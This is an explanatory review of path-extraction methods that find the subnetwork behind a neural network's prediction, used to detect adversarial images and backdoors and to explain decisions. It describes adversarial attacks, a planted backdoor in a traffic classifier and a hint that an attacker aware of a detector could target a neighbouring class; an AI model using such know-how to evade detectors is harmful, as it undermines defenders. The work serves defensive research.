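# Extracting the subnetwork behind a neural network's prediction, for anomaly detection and for explanation

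## Subnetworks, paths and their two uses

Path extraction methods find the small part of a trained neural network that matters most for its output on a particular input. Researchers developed them mainly for image classifiers and later for language models. Some wanted to flag inputs that a network processes abnormally, such as photographs that an attacker has altered. Others wanted to explain why a network gave a particular output. The same extracted part has often served both purposes, although they may require different parts.

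### How a layered network computes an output

A layered network consists of neurons, each of which holds a number called its activation. In the first layer, the activations are the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each neuron in a later layer receives the activations of the previous layer through weighted connections. It multiplies each activation by the connection's weight, adds up the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the networks discussed here, this function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −3 and no bias, incoming activations of 5 and 1 give it an activation of 10 − 3 = 7. If the incoming activations are swapped, the sum is 2 − 15 = −13 and the activation is zero. A neuron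 with zero activation is called dead for that input, and it adds nothing to the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and the class with the largest value is the prediction.

Most image classifiers are convolutional. A small grid of weights, called a filter, moves across the image and produces one activation at each position. Together these activations form a channel, in effect a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Each weight therefore serves many connections, so anyone describing part of such a network has to specify whether it consists of neurons, connections, weights or whole channels. In several of the papers below, "unit" means a channel.

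ReLU turns negative sums into zeros, so any one input leaves many neurons inactive. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) describes rectified networks as encoding an input in a sparse set of active neurons. This set is worth examining because it differs from input to input, but it is too large to serve as an explanation, and many of its neurons hardly affect the result.

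### Extracting a part of the network

A subnetwork is a subset of a trained network's neurons, channels or connections, with the original weights left unchanged. A path is a subnetwork that runs from the input side to the output. Most methods allow a path to include many neurons in each layer. To choose what to include, a method needs to measure contribution, which is how much a neuron or connection adds to the output for the given input. The simplest measure is activation times weight, which gives 10 for the first connection in the example above and −3 for the second. Other methods learn a gate for each channel, or search for paths by trial and error. Researchers who study language models use the word "circuit" for a subgraph of the computation that accounts for a behaviour.

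Extraction can cover more than one input. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, extract a path for each image, then take the union of the paths of all correctly classified training images in a class, and finally the union over the whole training set. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, make a matching distinction between local explanations, which concern one input, semi-local ones, which concern a group of similar inputs, and global ones, which concern the network as a whole. Below, a class path is the union or some other summary of the paths of many normal inputs with the same label. A union includes connections that were important for only one image in a thousand, and does not distinguish them from connections that were important for every image.

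The idea has older sources in network pruning and software engineering. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* defined a unit's relevance as how much the network's error rises when the unit is removed, and trimmed the least relevant units, partly to make the remaining network easier to understand. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleted individual weights by fixing them at zero. Their digit recogniser, which had about 2,600 adjustable weights, performed almost as well without 60% of them once they had retrained the rest. Retraining produces a new network, whereas an extracted subnetwork is part of the original one. Path profiling, a software engineering technique, counts how often each loop-free path through a routine executes, and Ball and Larus gave an efficient algorithm for it in *Efficient Path Profiling* (1996). Qiu and colleagues modelled their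 extraction on this technique, with neurons in place of blocks of code. In 2018, Yu, Qin and Chen reported in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* that filters in the higher layers of an image classifier specialise by class, which suggested that each class has its own path.

### How far neurons specialise by class

Yu and colleagues worked with VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For every filter, they computed the mean activation on images of each class and how strongly a small change in the filter's activation would change that class's output. The same groups of filters tended to rank high on both. Then, for one class at a time, they kept only the 10% of filters (52 out of 512) with the largest product of the two numbers in each of the last six convolutional layers. They left the lower layers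 whole because filters there respond to colours and edges that all classes share. They set the biases of the last layer to zero but changed nothing else and did no retraining. The reduced network accepted 98.6% of the images of its class and 11.0% of the images of other classes.

Yu and colleagues call the paths of different classes "almost exclusive", which seems too strong for these figures. In a test set with 1,000 images in each of ten classes, the two rates mean that a class's path would correctly accept 986 images and wrongly accept 990 of the 9,000 from other classes. A tenth of the upper filters is evidently enough to recognise a class, but is much worse at rejecting the other nine. Yu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary.

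Better evidence for specialisation comes from ablation: switching off part of a network, or replacing its activity with a fixed value, to see how the output changes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) set the weights and bias of one unit at a time to zero in AlexNet, an older convolutional classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. They also removed units in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. After ten removals, the class had lost more than 40% of its accuracy on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units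 mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

However, classification does not require specialised neurons, even though trained networks tend to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that discouraged units from responding more to one class than to others. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce this selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and nearly to zero with a loss of about 2%. A method that recognises classes by which neurons are active presumably has less information to use in such a network, even though the network classifies about as well.

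### Two questions about one path

Detection means checking whether the network handled an input as it handles normal inputs, and explanation means identifying what in the network produced the output. Software engineers had already faced both problems. *The Use of Program Profiling for Software Maintenance* (Reps, Ball and colleagues, 1997) proposed comparing the paths that a program executes before and after the year 2000 to find code that relied on two-digit years. In its example, a program reads customer records, computes each customer's age, branches on whether the age is below 15, and later takes a further branch for people with a college degree. No customer under 15 has a degree, so before 2000 the program never takes both the "under 15" branch and the "degree" branch for the same customer. In 2000 the current year reads as 00, so a graduate born in 1956 gets an age of −56 and the program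 takes both branches.

Comparing the recorded paths reveals this immediately. The mistake, however, is in the earlier line that subtracts one year from another, not in either of the two branches. Reps and colleagues state that the point where two runs diverge may not be the cause of the problem and only gives the programmer a place to start looking.

Paths are also harder to define for neural networks than for programs. A program executes some statements and skips others, so its path can be recorded directly, whereas a network computes every neuron for every input, so its path depends on the chosen measure of contribution and cut-off. Two methods can therefore extract different paths from the same forward pass, and we need a way to judge what is right or wrong with each.

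A path is sufficient if it reproduces the output when the experimenter ablates the rest of the network, and necessary if ablating the path destroys or changes the output. In a network with spare capacity, a path can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when either of two neurons is enough to carry a prediction. Both properties also depend on the input. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network with four on/off inputs, A to D, whose output had to be on when A and B were both on, and also when all four were off. One hidden unit learned to handle the rule and the other the exception. Pruning would remove the exception unit first, because the rest of the network is still right for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, but that unit is necessary when all four inputs are off.

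A path is faithful if it reflects the computation that the network performed on the input, beyond giving the same output. A sufficient path isn't necessarily faithful, because ablating some neurons can change the activations of others. For example, if one neuron keeps another at zero through a negative weight, ablating the first can activate the second, which may then produce the output through a computation that did not occur in the full network. This matters for explanation, but less clearly for anomaly detection, because a detector can be reliable without identifying what went wrong.

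### Anomalies, and how to score a detector

*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of anomaly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it; the change can be too small for a person to notice. An out-of-distribution input comes from a source unlike the training data, such as a photograph of clothing given to a classifier of handwritten digits. Noise includes random pixels and "fooling images", which are meaningless pictures that an algorithm has evolved until the network assigns them a class with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues recount an experiment in which networks classified such pictures as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, so low confidence alone is not a reliable sign of an anomaly.

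A detector gives each input a score, and papers usually report two measures of how well these scores separate anomalies from normal inputs. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC) is the probability that a random anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a random normal input. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The detection rate at 95% is the share of anomalies the detector catches when its threshold lets 95% of normal inputs pass.

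Suppose twenty normal inputs have anomaly scores of 1, 2, ..., 20, and four anomalies score 16.5, 17.5, 18.5 and 19.5. The anomaly has the higher score in 16 + 17 + 18 + 19 = 70 of the 80 possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, so the AUROC is 70/80, or 0.875. A threshold just above 19 lets 19 of the 20 normal inputs pass. Only the anomaly at 19.5 exceeds it, so the detection rate at 95% is 25%.

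Gaps like this, and larger ones, occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested a common baseline that uses the network's confidence in its top class as the score. For random Gaussian noise given to a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.903 while its detection rate at 95% was 7.75%. The noise images generally scored as more anomalous than most normal images, but few scored as more anomalous than the most anomalous 5% of normal images. An AUROC can also fall below chance. The same baseline reached only 0.167 at separating fooling images from photographs of house numbers, so it usually ranked the fooling image as more normal than the photograph. Even the 95% threshold is lenient for a working system, since it raises 500 false alarms per 10,000 normal inputs.

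### A toy network

A network small enough to compute by hand makes the two questions concrete. It has two inputs, neither of them ever negative, which the first-layer neurons a1 and a2 simply copy. Two further neurons and an output follow:

- b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2)
- b2 = ReLU(2·a1 − 3·a2)
- y = b1 + b2

Normal inputs have two equal values. For these inputs, the sum inside b2 is zero or negative, so b2 outputs 0 and the whole output comes from b1. For example, the input (2, 2) gives b1 = 4 and b2 = ReLU(4 − 6) = 0. The unusual input (4/3, 0) gives b1 = 4/3 and b2 = 8/3, because its second value is 0 and so doesn't offset the first value's positive contribution to b2.

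| Input | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Unusual: (4/3, 0) | 4/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4 |

The two inputs produce the same y, so y alone can't distinguish them. But the network computes y through a different path for the anomalous input, with two thirds of it coming from a neuron that is inactive for every normal input.

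## Critical data routing paths: one extraction offered for both uses

In a network as small as the one above, you can work out by hand which neuron produced the output. VGG-16 has about 4,000 channels in its convolutional layers, and most of them affect the output only through other channels. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) proposed using optimisation to find the important channels for a single image. It offered the resulting paths both as an explanation of the network's decision and as a way to detect adversarial examples.

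### Learning a gate for every channel

The method, Distillation Guided Routing, attaches a number λ, called a control gate, to every channel and multiplies the channel's activations by it. A gate of 0 switches the channel off, a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged, and a larger gate amplifies it. The weights of the network stay fixed. For a given image x, the method then looks for small gates that still preserve the network's prediction:

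minimise L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ · Σ|λ|, with every λ ≥ 0

Λ stands for all the gates together. The full network's output f(x) is a list of class probabilities p₁, p₂, ..., and the gated network's output f(x; Λ) is another such list, q₁, q₂, .... L is the cross-entropy between them, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the two lists are identical. The other term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the gates weighted by γ. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so if the network misclassifies an image, the method looks for gates that preserve the mistake.

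Wang and colleagues rule out negative gates because a negative gate would reverse the sign of a channel's activations and so disturb the network they want to interpret. They want most gates to be near zero because people find sparse models easier to understand.

The penalty is strong enough to change the prediction. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The cross-entropy is lowest, at 0.33, when the gated network gives the same probabilities. If the gated network instead gives 0.4 and 0.6, and so predicts the other class, the cross-entropy rises by 0.55 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.05, so switching off twelve channels lowers the penalty by 0.60, which more than offsets that rise. With about 4,000 channels available, the optimisation could easily arrive at gates that change the prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore accept only gates that preserve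 the most probable class (the top-1 prediction).

Wang and colleagues start with all gates at 1, which is the full network. They then take 30 steps of gradient descent on the same image, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, and keep every gate between 0 and 10. From the steps that preserve the top-1 prediction, they choose the gates with the lowest objective value. If no step preserves it, they reset all gates to 1, and the path is the whole network. They allow gates above 1 because switching off some channels changes the activations that later layers receive, and stronger signals from the remaining channels can compensate. The gated network is not strictly a subnetwork with its original weights, because a gate of 0.7 or 1.1 has the same effect as rescaling the channel's outgoing weights.

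These settings influence which channels end up in the path. If a channel has no effect on the prediction, for instance because it is dead, only the penalty acts on its gate. With the usual form of momentum, the gate starts at 1, is still at 0.40 after 20 steps, and reaches 0 on the 29th. In Wang and colleagues' illustration of the method, a channel is critical if its gate is above zero, so by that criterion a run with ten fewer steps would have included channels that contribute nothing.

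### Evidence that the path explains the decision

Wang and colleagues tested the method with VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The paths contained 13.51% of the channels on average, with a spread of ±4.19 points. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the method fell back on the whole network, but if the spread is a standard deviation across images and a fallback counts as 100%, it did so for fewer than one image in 400.

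The selection rule guarantees that the gates leave top-1 accuracy unchanged, at 70.79%, so this result is not evidence for the method. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable, is more informative. It fell only from 89.99% to 88.54% with the gates, so the gated network also preserves most of the ranking below first place.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran two greedy methods, which repeatedly remove the 2% of remaining weights or channels with the smallest norm until the top-1 prediction changes. Ranking by weights kept 89.23% of the network, and ranking by activations kept 88.77%. Both had a top-5 accuracy of about 85%, lower than that of the gated network. The gated network was also much smaller, but the comparison gives the gates an advantage. A greedy method stops at the first change of prediction and cannot rescale what remains, whereas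 gradient descent can pass through gates that give the wrong class and recover in a later step.

Wang and colleagues also tested the path by ablation, switching off critical channels in the full network, starting with those that had the largest gates. Switching off the top 1% of the path, which is five or six channels or 0.13% of all channels, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points. Switching off the whole path brought accuracy close to zero.

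The path is thus sufficient, at least with rescaled channels, and the ablation suggests that it is also necessary. However, Wang and colleagues compare only the effects of switching off channels with large and small gates. They don't report what happens after switching off five or six random channels, or the five or six with the largest activations. The first layers of VGG-16 have just 64 channels each, and all later layers depend on them, so losing a few could harm the prediction for any image. On the other hand, Zhou and colleagues removed random units from AlexNet with almost no effect, so a random control might well have supported the method.

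Neither test shows that the path is faithful, because both measure only outputs. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* later reported that about 8% of the neurons in the method's top 10% had been dead in the full network.

For further evidence, Wang and colleagues treated each image's list of gates as a description of how the network processed it. They clustered images by the gates of one layer at a time and compared the clusters with the true classes. The clusters matched the classes better in higher layers, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' observation that filters in higher layers specialise by class. Some of the match between clusters and classes probably comes from the method, since it chooses gates for their effect on the class probabilities.

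Within a class, the gates separated images by composition. Photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, fell into three main groups: side views of the fish, crouching anglers holding one, and harder images in which the fish had an unusual position or size, including one rotated photograph. Wang and colleagues suggest using such groups to find difficult examples in a dataset.

The groupings were also tested against human judgement. The images in each of 100 randomly chosen classes were clustered in two ways, by gates and by the activations of the network's last pooling layer. For each class, four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged which clusters looked more consistent. They preferred the gates in 52% of cases and the activations in 22%, and saw no difference in the other 26%. In a second comparison, with the gates of an earlier method called the Feedback network, they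 preferred the new gates in 38% of cases and the earlier ones in 35%. That is a difference of 12 judgements out of 400, which could easily be chance.

The workers saw only groups of photographs, not the paths. Their preference is good evidence that similar-looking images get similar gates. Wang and colleagues rightly treat this as a requirement for a good explanation, because an explanation should not change abruptly between near-identical images. But gates could meet this requirement without identifying the channels that produced the decision.

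### Evidence that the path detects adversarial examples

An adversarial example is almost identical to the original image, so the two paths should be similar in the lower layers. They should diverge higher up, because the network assigns the images to different classes. Wang and colleagues tested this with a standard attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method. In its targeted form, the attacker chooses a class in advance and shifts every pixel ten times, each time by 0.01 in the direction that makes this class more probable. In the untargeted form, each shift makes the correct class less probable, and the network assigns the image to whichever class ends up most probable.

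Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that the network classified it as a car wheel. For each layer, they correlated the gates of this adversarial image with those of the original, and with those of 50 ordinary images from the target class. In the higher layers, its gates became less like those of the original and more like those of real car wheels. The pattern was similar for an untargeted attack that ended in the class "borzoi", a breed of dog. When the target was "tiger cat", however, the divergence was hard to see. Tabby cats and tiger cats have overlapping paths, so moving from one class to the other changes few gates.

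This is a serious limitation, because most untargeted attacks end in a class close to the original one. For this reason, Wang and colleagues tested only targeted attacks in the detection experiment. They assigned the targets by randomly permuting the 1,000 classes. A random target usually has little in common with the original class, so the results below describe the easier case. An attacker who knew about the detector could aim for a neighbouring class. That would do little harm if the two classes were kinds of cat, but it could be dangerous if they were speed-limit signs.

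The detector is an ordinary classifier that takes an image's list of gates and labels the image as real or adversarial. Wang and colleagues tried random forest, AdaBoost and gradient boosting, which each combine many simple classifiers. They trained them on one, five or ten images per class, plus an adversarial version of each, and tested them on one new image per class and its adversarial version. On VGG-16, the AUROC ranged from 0.879, for a random forest trained on one image per class, to 0.919, for gradient boosting trained on five. An earlier method that looked for inconsistent features had a reported AUROC of 0.847.

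In their supplementary material, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on AlexNet, which has only five convolutional layers, and on ResNet-50, which is much deeper than VGG-16.

| Network | Channels in the path | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, gated network | AUROC of the detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.43% | 78.65% | 77.21% | 0.722–0.785 |
| VGG-16 | 13.51% | 89.99% | 88.54% | 0.879–0.919 |
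| ResNet-50 | 12.02% | 92.58% | 89.14% | 0.912–0.935 |

The gates gave the best detection on ResNet-50, where they preserved the ranking of classes least well, and the worst on AlexNet, where they preserved it best. These results give no sign that a path has to reproduce the output more closely to be useful for detection, but three networks are too few for a firm conclusion, especially as they differ in depth and in where the gates are placed. Detection may be better in a deeper network because the lower and higher parts of a path can diverge more.

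It is also unclear what the classifiers learned. The higher layers alone should not reveal an adversarial example, because they resemble those of a real image from the target class. The altered cat is unusual because it combines lower layers typical of a cat with higher layers typical of a car wheel. To recognise such combinations in general, a classifier would need to learn which ones are normal for each of 1,000 classes, yet it reached an AUROC of about 0.9 after training on one pair of images per class. It may have used something simpler that the adversarial images had in common. For example, repeated steps towards a target class may leave the network unusually confident, which would affect how small the gates can become before the prediction changes. A detector could work well using such a cue, but the cue would do little to explain why the network made the mistake.

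The cue might also be specific to the attack, and Wang and colleagues used the same attack for training and testing. More data from this attack helped only a little. With 50 training images per class and all 50,000 validation images as the test set, the AUROC on VGG-16 was between 0.908 and 0.929. They do not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which can be much worse than the AUROC suggests, as the Gaussian noise example showed.

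The detector needs examples of the anomaly it is supposed to find, which is a problem for anomalies that nobody has anticipated. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers had used this kind of path only to detect adversarial examples, not out-of-distribution inputs or noise. The detector is also slow, because each new image requires 30 rounds of optimisation to produce the gates that the classifier takes as input. Qiu and colleagues later compared their own paths with these on speed and accuracy.

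### From altered images to backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network, often by tampering with the training data. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a particular trigger, in which case it produces the output the attacker wants. Paths seem well suited to finding backdoors because many inputs can carry the same trigger, and the network may process all of them through the same few channels. An adversarial change, by contrast, is usually tailored to one image.

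Jiang, Wen and colleagues used similar gates to look for backdoors in *Interpretability-guided defense against backdoor attacks to deep neural networks* (2022) and *Critical path-based backdoor detection for deep neural networks* (2024). Jin, Jiang and colleagues cite both papers in *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences* (2025). They write that networks are vulnerable to backdoors because a trained network has many redundant neurons, in which an attacker can hide malicious behaviour.

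*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the connections that remain after removing all dead neurons, instead of learning gates. Finding these connections requires no optimisation, because a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula for any one input. In the toy network, b2 is dead for the normal input (2, 2), so y = a1 + a2 and each input value contributes 2. For the unusual input (4/3, 0), b1 and b2 are both active, so y = 3·a1 − 2·a2 and the input values contribute 4 and 0.

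Høyheim and colleagues compute such contributions for every record in a dataset and cluster the records by them. They treat the largest cluster as normal and, for each other cluster, look for the input features whose average contribution differs most from the average in the normal cluster. If triggered records form their own cluster, the trigger should be among the features found for it.

Høyheim and colleagues tested this on a network that classifies records of computer traffic as benign or malicious. It had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights, far fewer than an image classifier like VGG-16. They planted a backdoor that used the time-to-live field, which limits how many further hops a data packet can make. The backdoor worked with the trigger in only 1% of the samples. After finding the responsible feature, they compared the active paths of triggered and clean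 records, then deleted connections on the trigger's paths that ran from that feature to the first hidden layer. They report that this removed the backdoor without retraining and without worse results on normal traffic.

Removing the connections disabled the backdoor, which is better evidence about the path than a high AUROC would be. It does not show that an attacker put the connections there, because a very important legitimate feature or an accidental bias in the data can produce the same kind of cluster as a trigger. Høyheim and colleagues leave it to a specialist to judge the cause by inspecting the records in the suspicious cluster. The method also needs data in which the trigger occurs often enough to form a cluster, so a defender with only clean records could not use it to find a backdoor.

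## Effective paths: comparing an input's route with its class's route

Gates are slow to compute, and because they are continuous numbers, one image's gates are hard to combine with another's. Qiu and colleagues avoid both problems with the effective path, which they extract from the activations of a single forward pass. A connection is either in the path or not, so the paths of many images are easy to merge. The detector checks how much of an image's path lies inside the predicted class's path.

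### Tracing a path back from the prediction

Extraction starts in the last layer, at the neuron of the predicted class, and moves backwards. Suppose neuron p is in the path and has the value n_p before ReLU. Each neuron k in the layer below has an activation n_k and a connection to p with weight w_kp. The method looks for the smallest set K of these neurons that satisfies

Σ n_k · w_kp ≥ θ · n_p, summed over the neurons k in K

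The threshold θ is a fraction of n_p, usually 0.5. To find K, the method sorts the products from largest to smallest and adds them up until the sum reaches θ · n_p. The neurons in K and their connections to p join the path, and the method repeats this selection for each of these neurons until it reaches the image. A path can therefore contain many neurons per layer.

For example, if a neuron receives contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −1, its value is 8. With θ = 0.5, the first connection is enough. With θ = 1, the first two are enough, because 5 + 3 = 8. The negative contribution never enters the path.

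In a convolutional layer, a neuron is one position in a channel and receives input only from a small region of the layer below, its receptive field. The method treats it like any other neuron but sorts only the contributions from that region. Because each neuron is a single position, effective paths are finer than the gate-based paths of Wang and colleagues, which include or exclude whole channels.

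The toy network shows how the method treats the two inputs that produce the same output. For the normal input (2, 2), y is 4, so with θ = 0.5 the path needs contributions of at least 2. Neuron b1 supplies 4 and b2 supplies nothing, so b1 joins the path. b1 receives 2 from a1 and 2 from a2. Either is enough, so we break the tie by choosing a1. The path is a1→b1→y. All other normal inputs give the same path, so it is also the class path.

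The unusual input (4/3, 0) also gives y = 4, and b2 contributes 8/3 of that total, which is enough without b1. All of b2's activation comes from a1, so the path is a1→b2→y. Neither of its two connections is in the class path, so its similarity is 0/2 = 0, compared with 2/2 = 1 for a normal input.

However, the path does not fully explain the normal input. It leaves out a2, which contributes as much as a1, and if we kept only the connections in the path, y would be 2 instead of 4. The threshold applies to each neuron separately, so these losses can accumulate from layer to layer. Ignoring biases, a path through the eight layers of AlexNet with θ = 0.5 is guaranteed to carry only 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of the predicted class's value, though actual paths may carry much more.

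### Class paths and their overlap

After merging the paths of the whole training set, Qiu and colleagues counted the share of the network's connections that the result contained, with θ = 0.5:

| Network | Connections in the merged path |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

More than four fifths of VGG-16's connections were not needed to reach the threshold for any correctly classified training image. Qiu and colleagues mention that accuracy drops as soon as they switch off parts of the path, which suggests that at least some of it is necessary.

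To compare two classes, Qiu and colleagues divide the number of connections that both class paths contain by the number that at least one contains (the Jaccard coefficient). In LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the average over all pairs of digits is 0.46. They call this path specialisation. If two class paths are equally large, a coefficient of 0.46 means that each shares 63% of its connections with the other, which is more than the "about half" that Qiu and colleagues report. The digits 5 and 8 have the highest coefficient, 0.60, so by the same calculation they share three quarters of their connections. The digit 1 has the most distinctive path, with an average coefficient of 0.35, probably because of its simple shape.

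The overlap also depends on the dataset. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the method, compared class paths by their neurons. The average similarity was 36.2% for ten random ImageNet classes in AlexNet, but 61.2% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in ResNet18. The paper attributes the difference to CIFAR-10's classes being more alike, since they include both cats and dogs, for example. When classes are similar, a detector that compares paths has fewer differences to use.

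### How adversarial images differ from their predicted class

Qiu and colleagues score an image by the share of its connections that lie in the class path:

similarity = |S ∩ S_p| / |S|

S is the set of connections in the image's path, and S_p is the set in the path of its predicted class p. The comparison doesn't use the Jaccard coefficient because a class path is so much larger than an image's path that the coefficient would always be near zero.

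Each image added to a class path's union can contribute connections that later make an unusual input look normal. However, Gan and colleagues found that class paths begin to saturate after about 100 images and do not grow to include the whole network.

In LeNet, almost all normal test images had a similarity of 1, and most adversarial images scored lower. For AlexNet, Qiu and colleagues calculated the similarity for each layer. All the attacks lowered it in a similar pattern, with the largest drop in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, begin. This fits the mismatch between lower and higher layers that Wang and colleagues saw in their altered image of a cat.

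They also extracted a second path for each image, starting from the class that the network ranks second. For this path the pattern is reversed, and adversarial images match the class path more closely than normal images do. When an attack changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", "cat" often remains in second place, and the image still activates much of the cat path. A normal image's second-ranked class usually has no such connection to its content.

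The detector combines these scores into a joint similarity, Σ ω_l J_l − Σ ω′_l J′_l, where J_l and J′_l are the similarities in layer l for the top class and the second class, and the weights ω_l and ω′_l are nonnegative. It classifies an image as adversarial if the joint similarity is below a threshold. For AlexNet, the detector uses only 16 numbers per image, two for each of the eight layers, whereas the gate-based detector uses 1,152.

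### Detection results

Qiu and colleagues fitted the weights on 10% of their examples and tested on the rest. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they included untargeted attacks. Of the five attacks in the table, the basic iterative method (BIM) is the kind Wang and colleagues used, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is its single-step version. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack keep the overall change to the image small, while JSMA limits the number of pixels that change.

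| Untargeted attack | LeNet, handwritten digits | AlexNet, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| BIM | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| JSMA | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

*AUROC of the linear detector*

BIM was the hardest attack to detect on the two larger networks. Qiu and colleagues report that the second-ranked path behaves somewhat differently for this attack, perhaps because repeated steps push the original class out of second place. The targeted Carlini–Wagner attack was easier to detect than the untargeted one (AUROC 0.94 versus 0.86 on AlexNet). This supports the suspicion that Wang and colleagues' targeted attacks were an easy test.

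The detector also worked on inputs other than subtly altered images. For adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that cause a misclassification, the AUROC on AlexNet was 0.80 when the patch scale was a tenth of the image and 0.90 when it was half. For images of random noise it was 0.91. However, path similarity later failed on nonsense images that a network classified with high confidence. In a poster on the same work, Qiu and colleagues add an AUROC of 0.86 for images that the network classified wrongly. Low similarity may therefore be a sign of a mistake whether or not anyone tampered with the image, which would make sense because the class paths are built only from correctly classified images.

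Qiu and colleagues compared effective paths with gate-based paths by giving both to the same four kinds of classifier. Even the simplest, a linear detector, did better with effective paths than a random forest did with gate-based paths, except on patches and random noise. The linear detector's results also stabilised after only about 100 training images.

The difference was clearest for attacks missing from the training data. Qiu and colleagues trained the detectors on one attack, then added others one at a time, testing on all of them at each step. With effective paths, the results were already good for attacks not yet added. With gates, the linear detector's AUROC on targeted attacks rose abruptly once the training data included them. A gate-based detector thus seems to learn cues specific to an attack, a possibility that the results of Wang and colleagues had left open. However, most of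 the unseen attacks were similar to those in the training data, since they also made small changes to a photograph, so an attack of a different kind would be a harder test.

The paths require no knowledge of a specific attack because they come from normal images alone. Qiu and colleagues make this claim for their defence as a whole, but they fitted the detector's weights using adversarial examples.

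### Why the last three layers are enough

Effective paths are much faster to extract than gates, particularly if extraction stops before it reaches the image:

| Network | Gate-based path | Full effective path | Partial effective path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 106.4 s | 1.43 s | 0.43 s |
| ResNet-50 | 406.3 s | 68.32 s | 0.83 s |

*Extraction time per image*

Extraction can stop early with almost no loss of accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues extracted AlexNet's path one layer at a time, starting from the output, the AUROC stopped improving after three layers for every attack and after four for random noise. AlexNet's last three layers are fully connected, so the detector could ignore the connections within all five convolutional layers when detecting attacks. Gan and colleagues later found the same plateau in AlexNet with their own version of the method.

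This may be because the largest drop in similarity scores occurs where the convolutional layers end, and a path through the last three layers includes the connections that cross this boundary. The other useful sign, that the original class remains in second place, also appears near the output. The lower layers may well be the most normal part of an adversarial image's path, since they process an almost unchanged photograph.

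These layers are harder to leave out of an explanation. They turn pixels into edges, textures and parts of objects, and without them nobody can tell which features of the image led to the prediction. If a sticker on a stop sign makes the network classify it as a yield sign, a path through the last three layers could be enough to detect the anomaly, but nobody could use it to trace the error to the sticker.

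The choice of θ raises a similar problem. For the Carlini–Wagner attack on AlexNet, the AUROC was 0.77 with θ = 0.1, but between 0.84 and 0.87 for every value tested from 0.3 to 1. The path with θ = 0.3 is about ten times smaller than the path with θ = 1, so a detector can use the smaller one to save computation. But as explanations, the two paths imply very different amounts of the network were involved, and their detection results give little reason to prefer either.

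### Counting negative contributions

An effective path contains only connections that raise a neuron's value, and their contributions are measured from zero. In *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) argue that leaving out negative contributions makes the path incomplete, and that measuring from zero makes it imprecise because some connections carry a large value for any input. Their alternative, NNSlicer, adapts program slicing, a debugging technique that finds the statements in a program that affect a chosen variable.

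NNSlicer first calculates each neuron's average activation over the training data. For a new input, it works with the differences from these averages, written Δ. Moving backwards from the output, it calculates how much input neuron i contributes through neuron n:

contribution = C_n · Δn · w_i · Δx_i

Here C_n is the contribution already assigned to n, Δn and Δx_i are the differences for the two neurons, and w_i is the weight between them. NNSlicer ignores the smallest contributions and replaces each of the others with its sign, +1 or −1. It then adds up the signs for each neuron and each connection, and keeps those whose total is not zero.

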